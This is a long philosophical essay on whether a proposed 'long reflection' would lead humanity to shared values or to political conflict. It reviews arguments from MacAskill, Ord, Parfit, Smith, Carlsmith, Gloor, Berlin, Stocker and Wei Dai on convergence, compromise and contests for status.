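# Would a long period of collective reflection end in shared values or in political conflict?

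## The proposal for a long reflection and what would count as agreement

The long reflection is a proposed period of centuries or more in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking any irreversible step. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea at Oxford. Both also helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good. MacAskill described the period in interviews in 2018, and Ord gave it a central place in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on the risk of human extinction. They hope that people who start with very different values would come to agree on what kind of future to build. Critics expect a contest for status and power instead, or doubt that there is a single answer to agree on.

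MacAskill's case for waiting starts from past moral errors. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he gives the example of Immanuel Kant, a great philosopher who ranked races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. Kant's contemporaries found such views ordinary. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold equally bad views without noticing, and that a civilisation that spread to other stars now would take its moral mistakes with it.

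### Ord's three stages

Ord divides humanity's long-run strategy into three stages: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy that potential permanently, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

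The second half of that definition matters a great deal for a project lasting thousands of years. *What is existential security*, an essay that quotes *The Precipice*, reproduces Ord's numerical example. If humanity cut the risk to 1 per cent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it cut the risk by a further tenth every century (1 per cent, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on), it would have just over a 90 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. At a steady 1 per cent, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a reflection of 10,000 years and practically no chance of getting through a million. A long reflection therefore needs risk that is falling or extremely small, and institutions that can keep it that way for the whole period.

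Ord puts security first because later generations cannot go back and provide it. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) report in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* that he is content to leave the question of what an optimal world would be to people who will be free to build one. In the third stage, those people would carry out whatever plan the reflection produced.

### What the period would decide, and who would take part

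In the long reflection, people would debate which future would be best for humanity, including what is ultimately of value. MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people doing this for 10,000 years, with extinction risk close to zero and far more intelligence, technology and empirical knowledge than anyone has now. He would leave as much as possible open in advance, including the method of moral inquiry. At the outset, he would accept only improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as better empathy, more cooperation and more time.

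Estimates of how long the reflection would last differ by a factor of thousands. Ord's guess in *The Precipice*, quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), is centuries or more; in his interview he said the reflection could take as long as it needed. Wiblin and Harris introduce MacAskill's version as lasting hundreds or thousands of years, but in the same conversation MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years and of tens of thousands. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, also wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in its research agenda. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (September 2018), MacAskill suggested "a million years or something". None of these figures rests on an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill argues that even a million years of delay would use up very little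 of the time available, because Earth may stay habitable for another half a billion to a billion years and the stars will burn for far longer.

Most of life would carry on during the long reflection. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else, and he asks people to hold back only from major irreversible changes. He doesn't require a complete theory of value before anyone acts. People would only need to be confident about the broad shape of the goal before each such change.

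Settling other star systems is the standard example of a step that should wait. Suppose one party wants to send settlers because it thinks a galaxy full of flourishing people would be a great good. Another wants to leave the stars alone because it values untouched worlds and fears wars between distant colonies. A mistaken ban does limited harm as long as people can repeal it. Mistaken settlement is much harder to undo, since nobody on Earth could easily recall colonists who are many light years away and whose descendants may have formed purposes of their own. That would be lock-in, an event after which values or institutions can no longer change.

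It is less clear who would conduct this debate than the large numbers suggest. Ord writes of what "we" would decide, and he explained to Wiblin and colleagues that he was adopting the "perspective of humanity", which asks what all people, past, present and future, would do if they could act together as one agent. He added that this is often the wrong perspective, because the differences between people matter too. *Reading List Preview* develops this objection using Ord's own comparison to the Renaissance, which was made by a group of artists and scholars, without the involvement of most people alive at the time. The people who took part in a long reflection would be the reflective ones, and they might come to treat anyone who disagreed as someone who had not thought hard enough. Their agreement would therefore be poor evidence of agreement among the 10 billion.

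In his 2018 account, MacAskill also gave artificial intelligence a limited role. AI systems would supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but humans would judge what is right and wrong, at least at first.

### Ord's concession

Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, asked him whether the reflection might simply look like politics, with all its tribalism. Ord accepted that there would be fights and that present political discourse falls far short of what he has in mind. He wants a result that people in a thousand years would still accept, and he contrasted this with a battle that ends wherever the present balance of power forces the parties to stop.

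Ord also conceded that the parties might never agree. *The Precipice* ranks three aims. The best would be to find the true answer to the question of humanity's future, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, Ord would take the answer on which people would converge under an ideal process of reflection. But he allows that some disputes may be "beyond the power of reason to resolve", making even convergence impossible. The aim would then be the best available conciliation between the remaining views. A note in the book considers deals in which different worldviews divide the galaxies between them. In the interview, Ord said that one should expect intractable disagreement if ethics depends on what people happen to like and no theory is correct.

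MacAskill also allowed for the possibility that the reflection would fail. He suggested that part of civilisation might pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. He also considered giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He worried that many of these owners might miss the correct moral view, if one exists. He called an orderly reflection very unlikely, though he thought careful work could improve the odds.

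So the two main proponents do not make the proposal depend on convergence, but they do need a way to distinguish convergence from outcomes that resemble it.

### Four outcomes that can look alike

Suppose that after two thousand years of debate, humanity has a law against settling other star systems. Nearly everyone supports it in public, and nobody campaigns for repeal. At least four different histories could have made the question look settled.

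One is convergence, in which people who began with different values come to hold the same ones because of what they learned and considered. In this case, the would-be settlers examined the argument for filling the galaxy with people, stopped finding it persuasive, and now care about untouched worlds as their opponents do. A change of factual belief alone would not count. If the settlers only learned that distant colonies would almost certainly go to war, they might support the ban without changing their values, and they would stop supporting it if someone found a way to keep the peace.

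Under conformity, people profess the same values because dissent is punished. Here the settlers stopped saying what they believed after it lost them their posts and their friends. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating views one does not privately hold because of social pressure. Conformity can also turn into sincere belief. Children who never hear the case for settlement may grow up opposed to it, and a survey of their private opinions would find real agreement, even though that agreement resulted from the penalties their grandparents faced.

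In a compromise, both sides keep their values but accept a common arrangement. The settlers still want the stars, but they have given them up in return for the freedom to do as they like within the solar system. A compromise may last because each side thinks the terms are fair, or it may last only until one side is strong enough to demand better terms.

Meta-consensus is agreement on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate, without agreement on which is right. Both parties might accept that the interests of future people and the worth of untouched worlds deserve weight, and that a ban and a slow settlement programme are both defensible policies. They might also agree that no group may launch ships on its own authority. They would still dispute which policy is better while the ban stayed in place.

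The public record may be the same in all four cases, but they can be distinguished by changing something and seeing how people respond. If the penalties for dissent disappear, conformity tends to break down, at least among those who still remember the alternative. A shift in power strains a compromise that rested on power, whereas people who have converged have no reason to reopen the matter. A good new argument for settlement should sway people who reached their view through argument. Any real society would contain a mixture, and 10 billion people would almost certainly include some who were persuaded, some who were afraid and some who took a deal. *Better Futures*, Forethought's series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, treats two of these possibilities separately. It covers whether most people will come to aim at the good, and then what trade and compromise could achieve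 if only some do.

### Truth-tracking, with and without moral truths

A process is truth-tracking when its outcome depends on which view is correct or best supported, not on who holds it. What this means for moral questions depends on whether moral realists are right that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this.

If moral realism is right, there is a correct answer to whether settling the stars is the better course, and a truth-tracking reflection would tend towards it. It is hard to check whether a reflection tracks the truth, because nobody can change the moral facts to see whether the debate follows them, as one can change the temperature to test a thermometer. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so people who act on a false moral belief get no corrective signal from the world. But one can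 vary the things that ought to make no difference, and ask whether the case for settlement would have fared the same if the poorest faction had made it instead of the richest, and whether separate societies starting from different majorities would have ended with the same law. If the answer to both were yes, that would be encouraging but not proof, because all the societies might share a bias. *Reading List Preview* raises this worry and notes that any correction for a universal error could suffer from the same error.

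MacAskill reasons in the other direction. He told the Future of Life Institute that, if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they failed to, he said, he would be more doubtful that there is any fact of the matter. This inference depends on the quality of the process, because a failure to agree in a debate that money and fear had distorted would be weak evidence about whether moral truths exist.

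If anti-realism is right, reflection has no independent answer to track, but it can still bring people closer to what philosophers call their idealised values. These are what a person would value after reflection with full information and no reasoning errors. Reflection fails by this standard when propaganda, exhaustion or a factual mistake leads people away from those values. Two people's idealised values need not match. Even one person's may not be fully determinate, if hearing the same arguments in a different order would have left her with different convictions. Where differences between people persist, the most a process can do is produce an arrangement that reflects what each side values on reflection and how much. This could still be much better than an arrangement that reflects how much power each side has.

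Ordinary political conflict here means that coalitions, status, resources or force decide the outcome. The ban on settlement might pass because its supporters traded votes with an unrelated movement, or because admired people opposed settlement and others wanted to be like them. The owners of the launch sites might refuse to carry settlers, or might send them before the debate was over. Felix Stocker, a critic of the proposal, argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the rewards of moving first could make sending them early selfishly rational. Politics in this sense need not be violent or even unpleasant, and it usually involves plenty of argument. A reflection would also have parties and votes. The difference is whether the losing side would have won with better reasons and the same strength, or only with more strength.

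### Why the evidence is indirect

No society has ever put off its irreversible choices for centuries to think about value, so nobody has observed how such a period ends. Even a trial run would be limited evidence, because there would be no known correct answers to check its moral conclusions against, and its participants would be people as they are now, whereas the participants MacAskill envisions would have far greater intelligence and knowledge.

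The remaining evidence is about parts of the process. Philosophical arguments bear on whether reasons could bring different people to the same values, and arguments from incentives bear on whether people would follow those reasons when they had something to lose. Mathematical models show when groups agree or stay divided, given assumptions about how people influence one another. Experiments with deliberating groups observe real changes of mind, over hours or days. Surveys cover decades and large populations, but they record what people tell an interviewer, which conformity can distort. Past moral changes, such as the abolition of slavery, unfolded over the right sort of timescale, but argument and power both contributed and their effects are hard to separate. Long-lived constitutions and settlements are the best guide to what keeps an agreement in force after its makers have died, whether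 or not anyone's values had changed when they made it.

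## Philosophical arguments about whether reflection leads people to the same values

Many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society in different ways. Good evidence about those effects could settle their disagreement. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. A society that spent thousands of years correcting both kinds of mistake would resolve many of its present disagreements, and optimists about the long reflection think few would remain.

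The philosopher Patrick Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist even among people who were rational, willing to revise their views and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Suppose two parties disputing whether to settle the stars knew exactly how many people would live in the colonies, how happy they would be and how often they would go to war. They might still disagree about whether all those happy lives were worth more than an untouched galaxy. Hassan notes that many philosophers think moral realism is false if any such disagreement exists. A realist can reject that inference, because some truths may be unknowable, like facts about the distant past that left no trace. But a realist who argues this gives up the best reason for expecting reflection to end in agreement.

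### Parfit on the meeting of moral theories

The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show that the major moral theories disagree less than they seem to. In *On What Matters*, he compared three traditions that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Kantians ask which principles everyone could will to be universal laws. Contractualists, in T. M. Scanlon's version, ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Parfit (2017) restated his conclusion, which he called the Triple Theory, in *Responses*. He argued that with two revisions to Kant's formula and some to Scanlon's, both support rule consequentialism.

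Parfit argues, roughly, that everyone has an impartial reason to want the rules that would make things go best. Some people would do better under other rules, but he thinks their personal reasons are never strong enough to make choosing the best rules irrational, so everyone could rationally choose them. Any other rules would be impartially worse and would burden someone who lacked sufficient reason to accept them. The best rules are therefore the only ones that everyone could rationally choose, and nobody could reasonably reject them.

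Parfit quotes a critic, the philosopher Simon Kirchin, who asks whether people should be content to throw out so much of three familiar theories in return for simple, unified guidance. A Kantian who thinks lying is wrong whatever its results would see little of Kant in the revised formula. Marius Baumann, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that the main flaw is that the three theories would still explain differently why acts are wrong, even if they condemned exactly the same ones. He compares them to rival scientific theories that fit all the same evidence but explain it in incompatible ways. Philosophers have traditionally used the possibility of such theories to argue against realism.

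A larger problem for the long reflection is that people can accept rule consequentialism, which recommends the rules with the best results, without agreeing on which results are best, and that is what they would be trying to work out. Those who want a galaxy full of flourishing people and those who want to leave the galaxy alone could both accept the Triple Theory and still disagree about what to do with it.

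The agreement Parfit describes also exists only in his own writing, where he revises other people's views for them. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he found his apparent disagreement with thinkers such as Bernard Williams and Friedrich Nietzsche deeply unsettling. In his last volume he tried to read several opposing accounts of what morality is as attempts to describe the same reality as his own. His strong desire for agreement may have led him to find more of it than the other philosophers would.

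### Smith's fully rational agents

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that there is some reason to expect ideal, fully rational people to end up with the same desires. David Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) describes Smith's fully rational agent. She has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and she deliberates correctly, which means using her imagination, being free of depression and apathy, and caring whether her desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions specifies a particular desire, so Smith doesn't get agreement simply by calling everyone who disagrees irrational.

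Such agents would still prefer different drinks. Smith accepts this and treats a taste for beer or wine as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that, if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Both drinkers then want the same thing for anyone in given circumstances.

Sobel replies that many preferences don't work like this, using the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it if she ever comes to like it, so her dislike is a taste. Someone who opposes cruelty wants never to be cruel, even if her desires change, so her opposition is an ideal. Smith's agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the ideals. But some ideals are purely personal. Sobel mentions people who want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring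 how they look, but who don't think anyone else must do the same. A would-be settler may feel this way about exploration. She wants to remain an explorer and sees becoming content at home as a loss. It is hard to think of a fact or an inference that would make her give up this ideal or make everyone else adopt it.

Smith also argues that without convergence, nobody would have reasons to do anything, because each person's reasons would rest on whatever desires she happened to start with. Sobel answers that his own preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in just this way and still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. Even if Smith were right that having reasons requires convergence, his argument couldn't support a prediction that people will converge. If perfectly rational people failed to converge, it would only follow that they had no reasons.

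### Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard for success

In 2018, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. In the 2025 Forethought essay, he and Moorhouse argue that this probably wouldn't happen, at least not in the form that matters. For them, convergence must be widespread, accurate and motivating, which means that most people with power would have to understand what makes the future good and care enough to bring it about. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a future in which decision-makers avoid all major moral mistakes.

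The motivation has to be a readiness to do what is best, whatever that is. Philosophers call this motivation "de dicto". Suppose Alice fights poverty and believes that nothing she could do would be better. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she is committed to fighting poverty rather than to doing what is best. If everyone were like Alice, people might debate value flawlessly and then ignore the result.

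The standard is strict because Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, in the previous essay of their series, that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value. People can still reach a rare outcome if they try to. Very few arrangements of metal will fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Some readers of the essay's drafts were so confident people would pursue the right outcome that they thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a near-best future.

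### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this is largely because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one person is a hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience makes a life go well, and another thinks a life goes well when people get what they want. Both will vote for a new hospital, but once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape minds, they will want different things. The hedonist may aim for undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any wishes left to satisfy. The other person may see that life as close to worthless.

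Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. As the Forethought essay points out, people who voice unusual moral views risk disapproval and make it harder for others to trade and cooperate with them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The two philosophers don't find past moral progress reassuring either, partly because anyone brought up on modern values will think history has moved in the right direction.

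They also compare moral reflection to walking. If two people leave the same spot in directions five degrees apart, they will be less than a metre from each other after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so in this comparison its views are still near the starting point.

But the essay's diagram of reflection as a partly random walk assumes that nothing draws people's views together, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a moral view moves one step left or right at random every year. After 10,000 years, it will typically be about 100 steps from where it began. If every view also moves 1 per cent of the way back towards some common point each year, its typical distance from that point will level off at about seven steps, however long the walk goes on. A realist would say that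 the truth exerts a pull of this kind, and a believer in a shared human nature would say that common needs and feelings do. The diagram doesn't show whether such a pull exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill take up that question by asking what would follow if moral realism were true and what would follow if it were false.

### If there are moral truths

If moral realism is true, people who reason well should be more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But the moral truth may not resemble what people already want. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as very weird, even alien, and they doubt that people would act on it.

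How this would go wrong depends on whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong will be at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would require them to give up too much, as many avoid being lectured about how much they should give to charity. Externalists hold that someone can believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. Everyone might then accept the correct view but behave as before, like the many people who agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

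Some people would decline to act on the conclusions of their own reflection even if they knew what those would be. In an example from the Forethought essay, a man considering a birthday present for his partner suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, he could no longer justify favouring his partner over a stranger. He may well buy the present anyway. Explaining the arguments to him might not change his mind, because an argument that would convince him after a million years of thought might not convince him in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

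Many realists would reject the premise that moral truth is alien. Aristotelians think that ethics concerns what makes human lives go well and so can't be far removed from human needs. Others treat firm and widely shared convictions, such as the wrongness of torturing people for fun, as the best evidence about morality. If a theory contradicted most of those convictions, they would take that as a sign that it was false. One could reply that physics began with common sense about space and time and ended up far from it. But experiments forced physicists to revise their views, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable.

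The point about motivation also looks weaker over the timescale of a long reflection. The Sumerian priest could not have understood online privacy, but people living 4,500 years later do. Over 10,000 years, a strange moral view could become familiar to children who grew up with it. But children can grow up just as comfortable with a false view, so time would remove an obstacle to acting on the truth without making people more likely to accept it.

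### If there are none

In discussing anti-realism, Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on people's own attitudes. In the simplest version, a thing is good from Alice's perspective if she prefers it, so accurate convergence would mean everyone adopting her current preferences. Bob could say the same about his own preferences, and people can't adopt both sets if they conflict.

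A more careful subjectivist appeals to people's idealised values instead of their present preferences. Different people's idealised values might match if there were one objectively correct way to idealise a person, but people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that such objective standards exist. If each person instead reflects in the way that seems best to her, the Forethought essay finds too many "free parameters", or choices that reason leaves open, to expect a match. She must decide how much weight to give her intuitions as against simple principles, whether to remove her inconsistencies, and how far to let reflection change her starting views. She must also decide exactly what makes a life go well, whether anything besides welfare matters, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

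Moorhouse and MacAskill test whether reflection leads people to the same values by taking the most favorable case they can find. Two people reflect until both accept classical utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. The two would still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences that no human has ever had.

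Suppose Ada thinks the best experience is serene absorption and Ben thinks it is exhilaration. Each believes the other's favourite produces only a thousandth as much happiness as their own from the same amount of energy. If Ada's view governs the whole universe, Ben will think 99.9 per cent of the possible value has been lost. If they divide the universe equally, each will think about half has been lost. Under realism, at least one of them is mistaken and further inquiry might reveal who, but under anti-realism there may be nothing more to find out.

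The example is much weaker if the numbers are closer together. If Ben thought serene absorption was nine tenths as good as exhilaration, he would lose only a tenth of the value under Ada's rule, and the two would have little reason to argue. So the argument depends heavily on the claim that few kinds of future come close to the best possible. Someone who thinks that many different kinds of joyful, free and interesting life come close will find imperfect agreement good enough.

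Believers in shared human nature can also reply that all humans have much the same brain and evolutionary history, so their reflection should run along similar lines. Some of the resulting agreement would be deep. Two peoples who wanted entirely different things from life would probably both forbid theft and value promises, because any society works better that way. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that shared preferences are far too weak to lead everyone to the same precise view. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. They add that people may alter their own minds and become very different kinds of being. A long reflection might postpone the most drastic of these changes, since they would be hard to reverse, and so keep human nature more uniform. However, the participants in MacAskill's own version are far more intelligent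 than anyone alive now.

This leads Moorhouse and MacAskill to think it more likely that hardly anyone would converge on reflection, or that many kinds of mind would, than that only humans would. Many people suppose instead that humans would converge with one another, while aliens and artificial minds would not. For minds to converge on one small set of values out of the many possible, something in the world would have to lead them to it. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the rest, or the value of an experience might be apparent to whoever has it, so that anyone who tried Ben's exhilaration would come to believe in its worth. In either case, there would be no reason to expect only humans to converge.

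### Abundance and patience

Two further hopes do not depend on persuasion. One is that people will act more altruistically as they become richer. Most people care a lot about their own comfort and a little about the good of others, and the value of extra comfort falls quickly as they get more of it. Suppose a woman's satisfaction equals the natural logarithm of what she spends on herself, plus one millionth of what she gives away, both measured in pounds. She will spend the first million pounds on herself, because until then another pound adds more satisfaction spent than given, and she will give away the rest. She would therefore give away half of a fortune of two million pounds and 99.9 per cent of a fortune of a billion, although her concern for others is the same in both cases.

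The Forethought essay accepts that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whatever they don't tire of, but that need not be the good of others. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galactic-scale art than a rival has. If the woman's satisfaction also rose by two millionths for every pound she spent on her collection, she would put everything beyond her first half million pounds into it and give nothing away, however rich she became.

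Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how much billionaires give away now. Billionaires hold around 16 trillion dollars, which would yield 800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5 per cent. They give away about 50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. This is only weak evidence, as they acknowledge, and some billionaires may be holding their money to give it away later. But even greater generosity would not bring people to the same values. If Ada and Ben each gave their whole fortune to the good as they understood it, they would spend more than before on different ends.

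The other hope is that the values of people who care about the distant future could come to dominate without anyone changing their mind, because these people tend to save more and may have more children. If they hold 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half of everything after about 460 years and more than 99 per cent after a thousand.

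Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the most important decisions may come too soon for this to work. That objection has less force against a successful long reflection, which would delay those decisions for long enough. They also object that patient people may be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology, and that it might even turn out to be right to care less about the distant future. This is harder to answer. Moreover, if savers' values prevail simply because their wealth grows faster than everyone else's, they would prevail even if the arguments for them were poor, so the outcome would not be convergence and would not track the truth.

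### One person with several idealised selves

Even one person may not have a single set of idealised values for reflection to uncover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2021 essay, which Forethought cites, how anyone could choose the procedure that defines those values.

A mind that held all the facts would have to be enormously larger than a human one, and its wishes might make no sense to the person it started from, so giving a person all the facts may not be as neutral as it looks. Facts also can't tell her how to choose between two things she wants for their own sake. She could pick a procedure that suits her present values, but those values may conflict about procedures too. Leaving the choice to her idealised self is circular, because she needs a procedure to know which self that is. Asking whether the resulting self approves of the process that produced it doesn't help, since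 a successful brainwashing would pass that test.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Someone who believes in moral truth can say that one of these reactions is mistaken. A subjectivist has to decide which reaction to trust without an independent standard.

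Lukas Gloor's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022), a sequence of nine posts, makes a related case. In the last post, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he imagines reflecting under nearly perfect conditions, with unlimited time, expert advice and the ability to run copies of oneself through different lives. A person could find out whether she would hold other values if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. If small changes like this led her to confident but very different conclusions, Gloor would call her values under-defined, meaning that even someone who knew everything about her could not give a uniquely correct account of what she values.

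The order in which people hear arguments can matter because they use their existing beliefs to judge new ones. Suppose a student is convinced by the argument for creating as many happy lives as possible, then hears that untouched worlds have value in themselves and dismisses the idea as sentiment. Her sister, who hears the arguments in the reverse order, comes to care about untouched worlds and then rejects the argument for filling the galaxy with happy lives because she finds its consequences absurd. Both sisters have reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which their principles fit their judgements about particular cases, and neither has missed a fact or made a logical error.

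If the order in which people meet arguments affects the values they end up with, reflection across a whole society could produce either lasting disagreement or an agreement that means little. People who met the arguments in many different orders might remain divided. If every school taught the arguments in the same order, everyone might agree, but a different order would have led them to agree on something else.

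Gloor adds that nobody can set up a period of reflection without making judgement calls. A person who thinks alone may become lonely and bored, but companions bring their own values, and the person may want to impress them. A calm retreat removes the urgent problems that lead many people to devote themselves to a cause. He concludes that people partly discover their idealised values and partly create them by committing to certain principles.

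A realist would expect many of these effects to fade as people learned more, just as two juries that heard the same evidence in different orders might still reach the same verdict if the evidence was strong enough. Carlsmith himself doubts that the differences would extend to every value. He thinks it very unlikely that any plausible idealised version of himself would want to spend its resources torturing cats. Reflection might therefore lead people to reject the same terrible futures even if they never agreed on the best one.

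### Goods that exclude one another

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed that some genuine goods cannot be combined. Stocker uses this idea to argue that the long reflection may have no answer to find. His main example is the conflict between the Classical and Christian traditions, the two that did most to shape Western thought. Both ideals are attractive, he argues, but in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the Classical model without systematically violating Christian morality. The Classical world also had conflicting ideals of its own. A city had to trade off the broad political participation and freedom from interference that Athens offered its citizens against the discipline and shared purpose that Sparta offered under kings and an aristocracy.

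Stocker accepts that all value systems may share something, such as the Golden Rule. But he thinks this is far too little, because the reflection would have to identify the best way to organise society, and people might reasonably prefer different ways even after perfect reflection.

His historical examples are open to question. Greek cities were poor and often at war, and Sparta's citizens could live as full-time soldiers only because serfs grew their food. Goods that excluded each other under those conditions might be easier to combine in a rich and peaceful world. Athens and Sparta also existed at the same time, so goods that can't be combined in one city may still flourish in separate cities.

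Berlin's pluralism is also compatible with considerable agreement. He did not think that values were mere matters of taste, and a realist can accept that there are several real goods with no common measure. After long reflection, everyone might come to believe this. They would then have reached a meta-consensus, in which everyone recognises both the Athenian and the Spartan ideal as worth pursuing, while some still choose Athens and others Sparta. Berlin's argument counts most against agreement where humanity has to make a single choice for everyone. For example, humanity could settle one galaxy and leave another untouched, but it couldn't do both with the same galaxy.

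### How good they expect the future to be

MacAskill became more optimistic about the future overall, despite doubts about convergence. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after meeting some of the arguments in the Forethought essay, then lowered it slightly after closer study, to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are his personal judgements of how good the future will be on average, not of how likely people are to agree. A future worth 5 per cent of the best possible could still be far better than the present.

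Much of the increase comes from the possibility of compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a near-best future is one in which only some people, perhaps a small minority, come to hold the correct view and care about acting on it, and then make deals with everyone else. For the same reason, they worry about threats and about a few people gaining most of the power, either of which could destroy much of the value.

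They also advise people to act as though broad convergence is possible. If nobody converges, a person's best hope of a future she would value is to gain power for herself, but even a hundredfold increase in an ordinary person's power would secure only about a millionth of the possible value. If many minds would converge under good conditions, she can do more by helping to create those conditions. Gloor thinks this kind of wager should persuade only people who lack firm moral convictions. Someone unsure what to value has little to lose by trusting a long process of reflection, but someone with settled convictions would be risking a cause she already believes in.

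## Arguments that reflection would become a contest for status and power

Even if good reasons could lead people to the same values, critics of the long reflection doubt that people would follow those reasons when doing so meant losing friends, rank or wealth. Some expect participants to use moral argument mainly to gain status and prove their loyalty, so that the most rewarding view would win instead of the best supported one. Others point out that somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting before the debate was over, and that whoever could do this would have great power over the debate's outcome.

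### Morality as a status game

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, once thought that a stable world government could give humanity all the centuries it needed for philosophy. By 2019 he had become much more pessimistic, because recent cultural changes in the United States had convinced him that moral views often spread through unstable social dynamics that nobody understands well, rather than through philosophers gradually finding better arguments.

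Dai thinks everyday morality is largely a status game, in which people gain standing by displaying whatever virtues their group admires and lose it by falling short. He thinks humans evolved moral feelings because these helped their ancestors win such games, or at least not lose them. He finds it surprising that anyone tries to be impartial.

Someone competing for status may still be sincere. A young scholar's teachers and friends might all admire restraint and think that plans to settle the stars are greedy. Because they praise her for pointing out weaknesses in the case for settlement, she would notice those more readily than weaknesses in the case against it. Her conclusion would then depend on who her friends are, even though she never lies.

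In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objects that the name "long reflection" implies that humanity's main problem is a shortage of time. He lists eight flaws that he thinks could take a very long time to correct, including the lack of a workable moral theory, poor judgement about long-term strategy and a failure to notice how poor that judgement is. He adds that people are easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible philosophy. He also argues that, in most places, people competing for moral status lose standing when they think carefully.

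Another flaw on his list is the desire for things that only some people can have, such as power and rank. If each of 10 billion people wants to be among the most admired 1 per cent, 9.9 billion will be disappointed. Abundance might make people more generous with their money, but it can't increase the number who rank that highly.

In online discussions, several people have objected that Dai uses status to explain too much. They say he concludes that people care about status whether they talk about it or avoid the subject, because he takes avoidance as a sign that they are hiding how much they care. Dai answers that he relies on behaviour that is otherwise hard to explain. Moral views differ widely between communities, people abandon convictions without having met a new argument, and whole groups become extreme together. But these patterns have other possible causes. For example, children learn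 the beliefs of the culture that raises them, and a group's average view becomes more extreme when its moderates leave. Dai has accepted that his evolutionary claim was too strong.

Even if status is not the reason people have morals, it could still distort debate during the long reflection. How much it does so depends on what earns status. Scientists compete fiercely for reputation, but a physicist who wants lasting fame has to make claims that survive other people's experiments. Dai similarly says that members of LessWrong, the online forum where he does much of his writing, gain status by showing where others have not been careful or sceptical enough, although he admits that this game must look as absurd from outside as any other. In moral philosophy, the only judges are other people, who may reward a claim because they like hearing it.

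Safety might make the contest for status worse. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Dreamtime Social Games* that societies under threat tend to give status to people with the skills they need, such as hunters in a famine, warriors in a war, and explorers when the group must find a new home. In safer times, people go back to admiring abilities with less obvious uses. The long reflection would begin only after humanity reached existential security, so people would be unusually free to reward wit, charm or purity for its own sake. But careful moral philosophy also has no obvious use for survival, so a safe society could admire it too.

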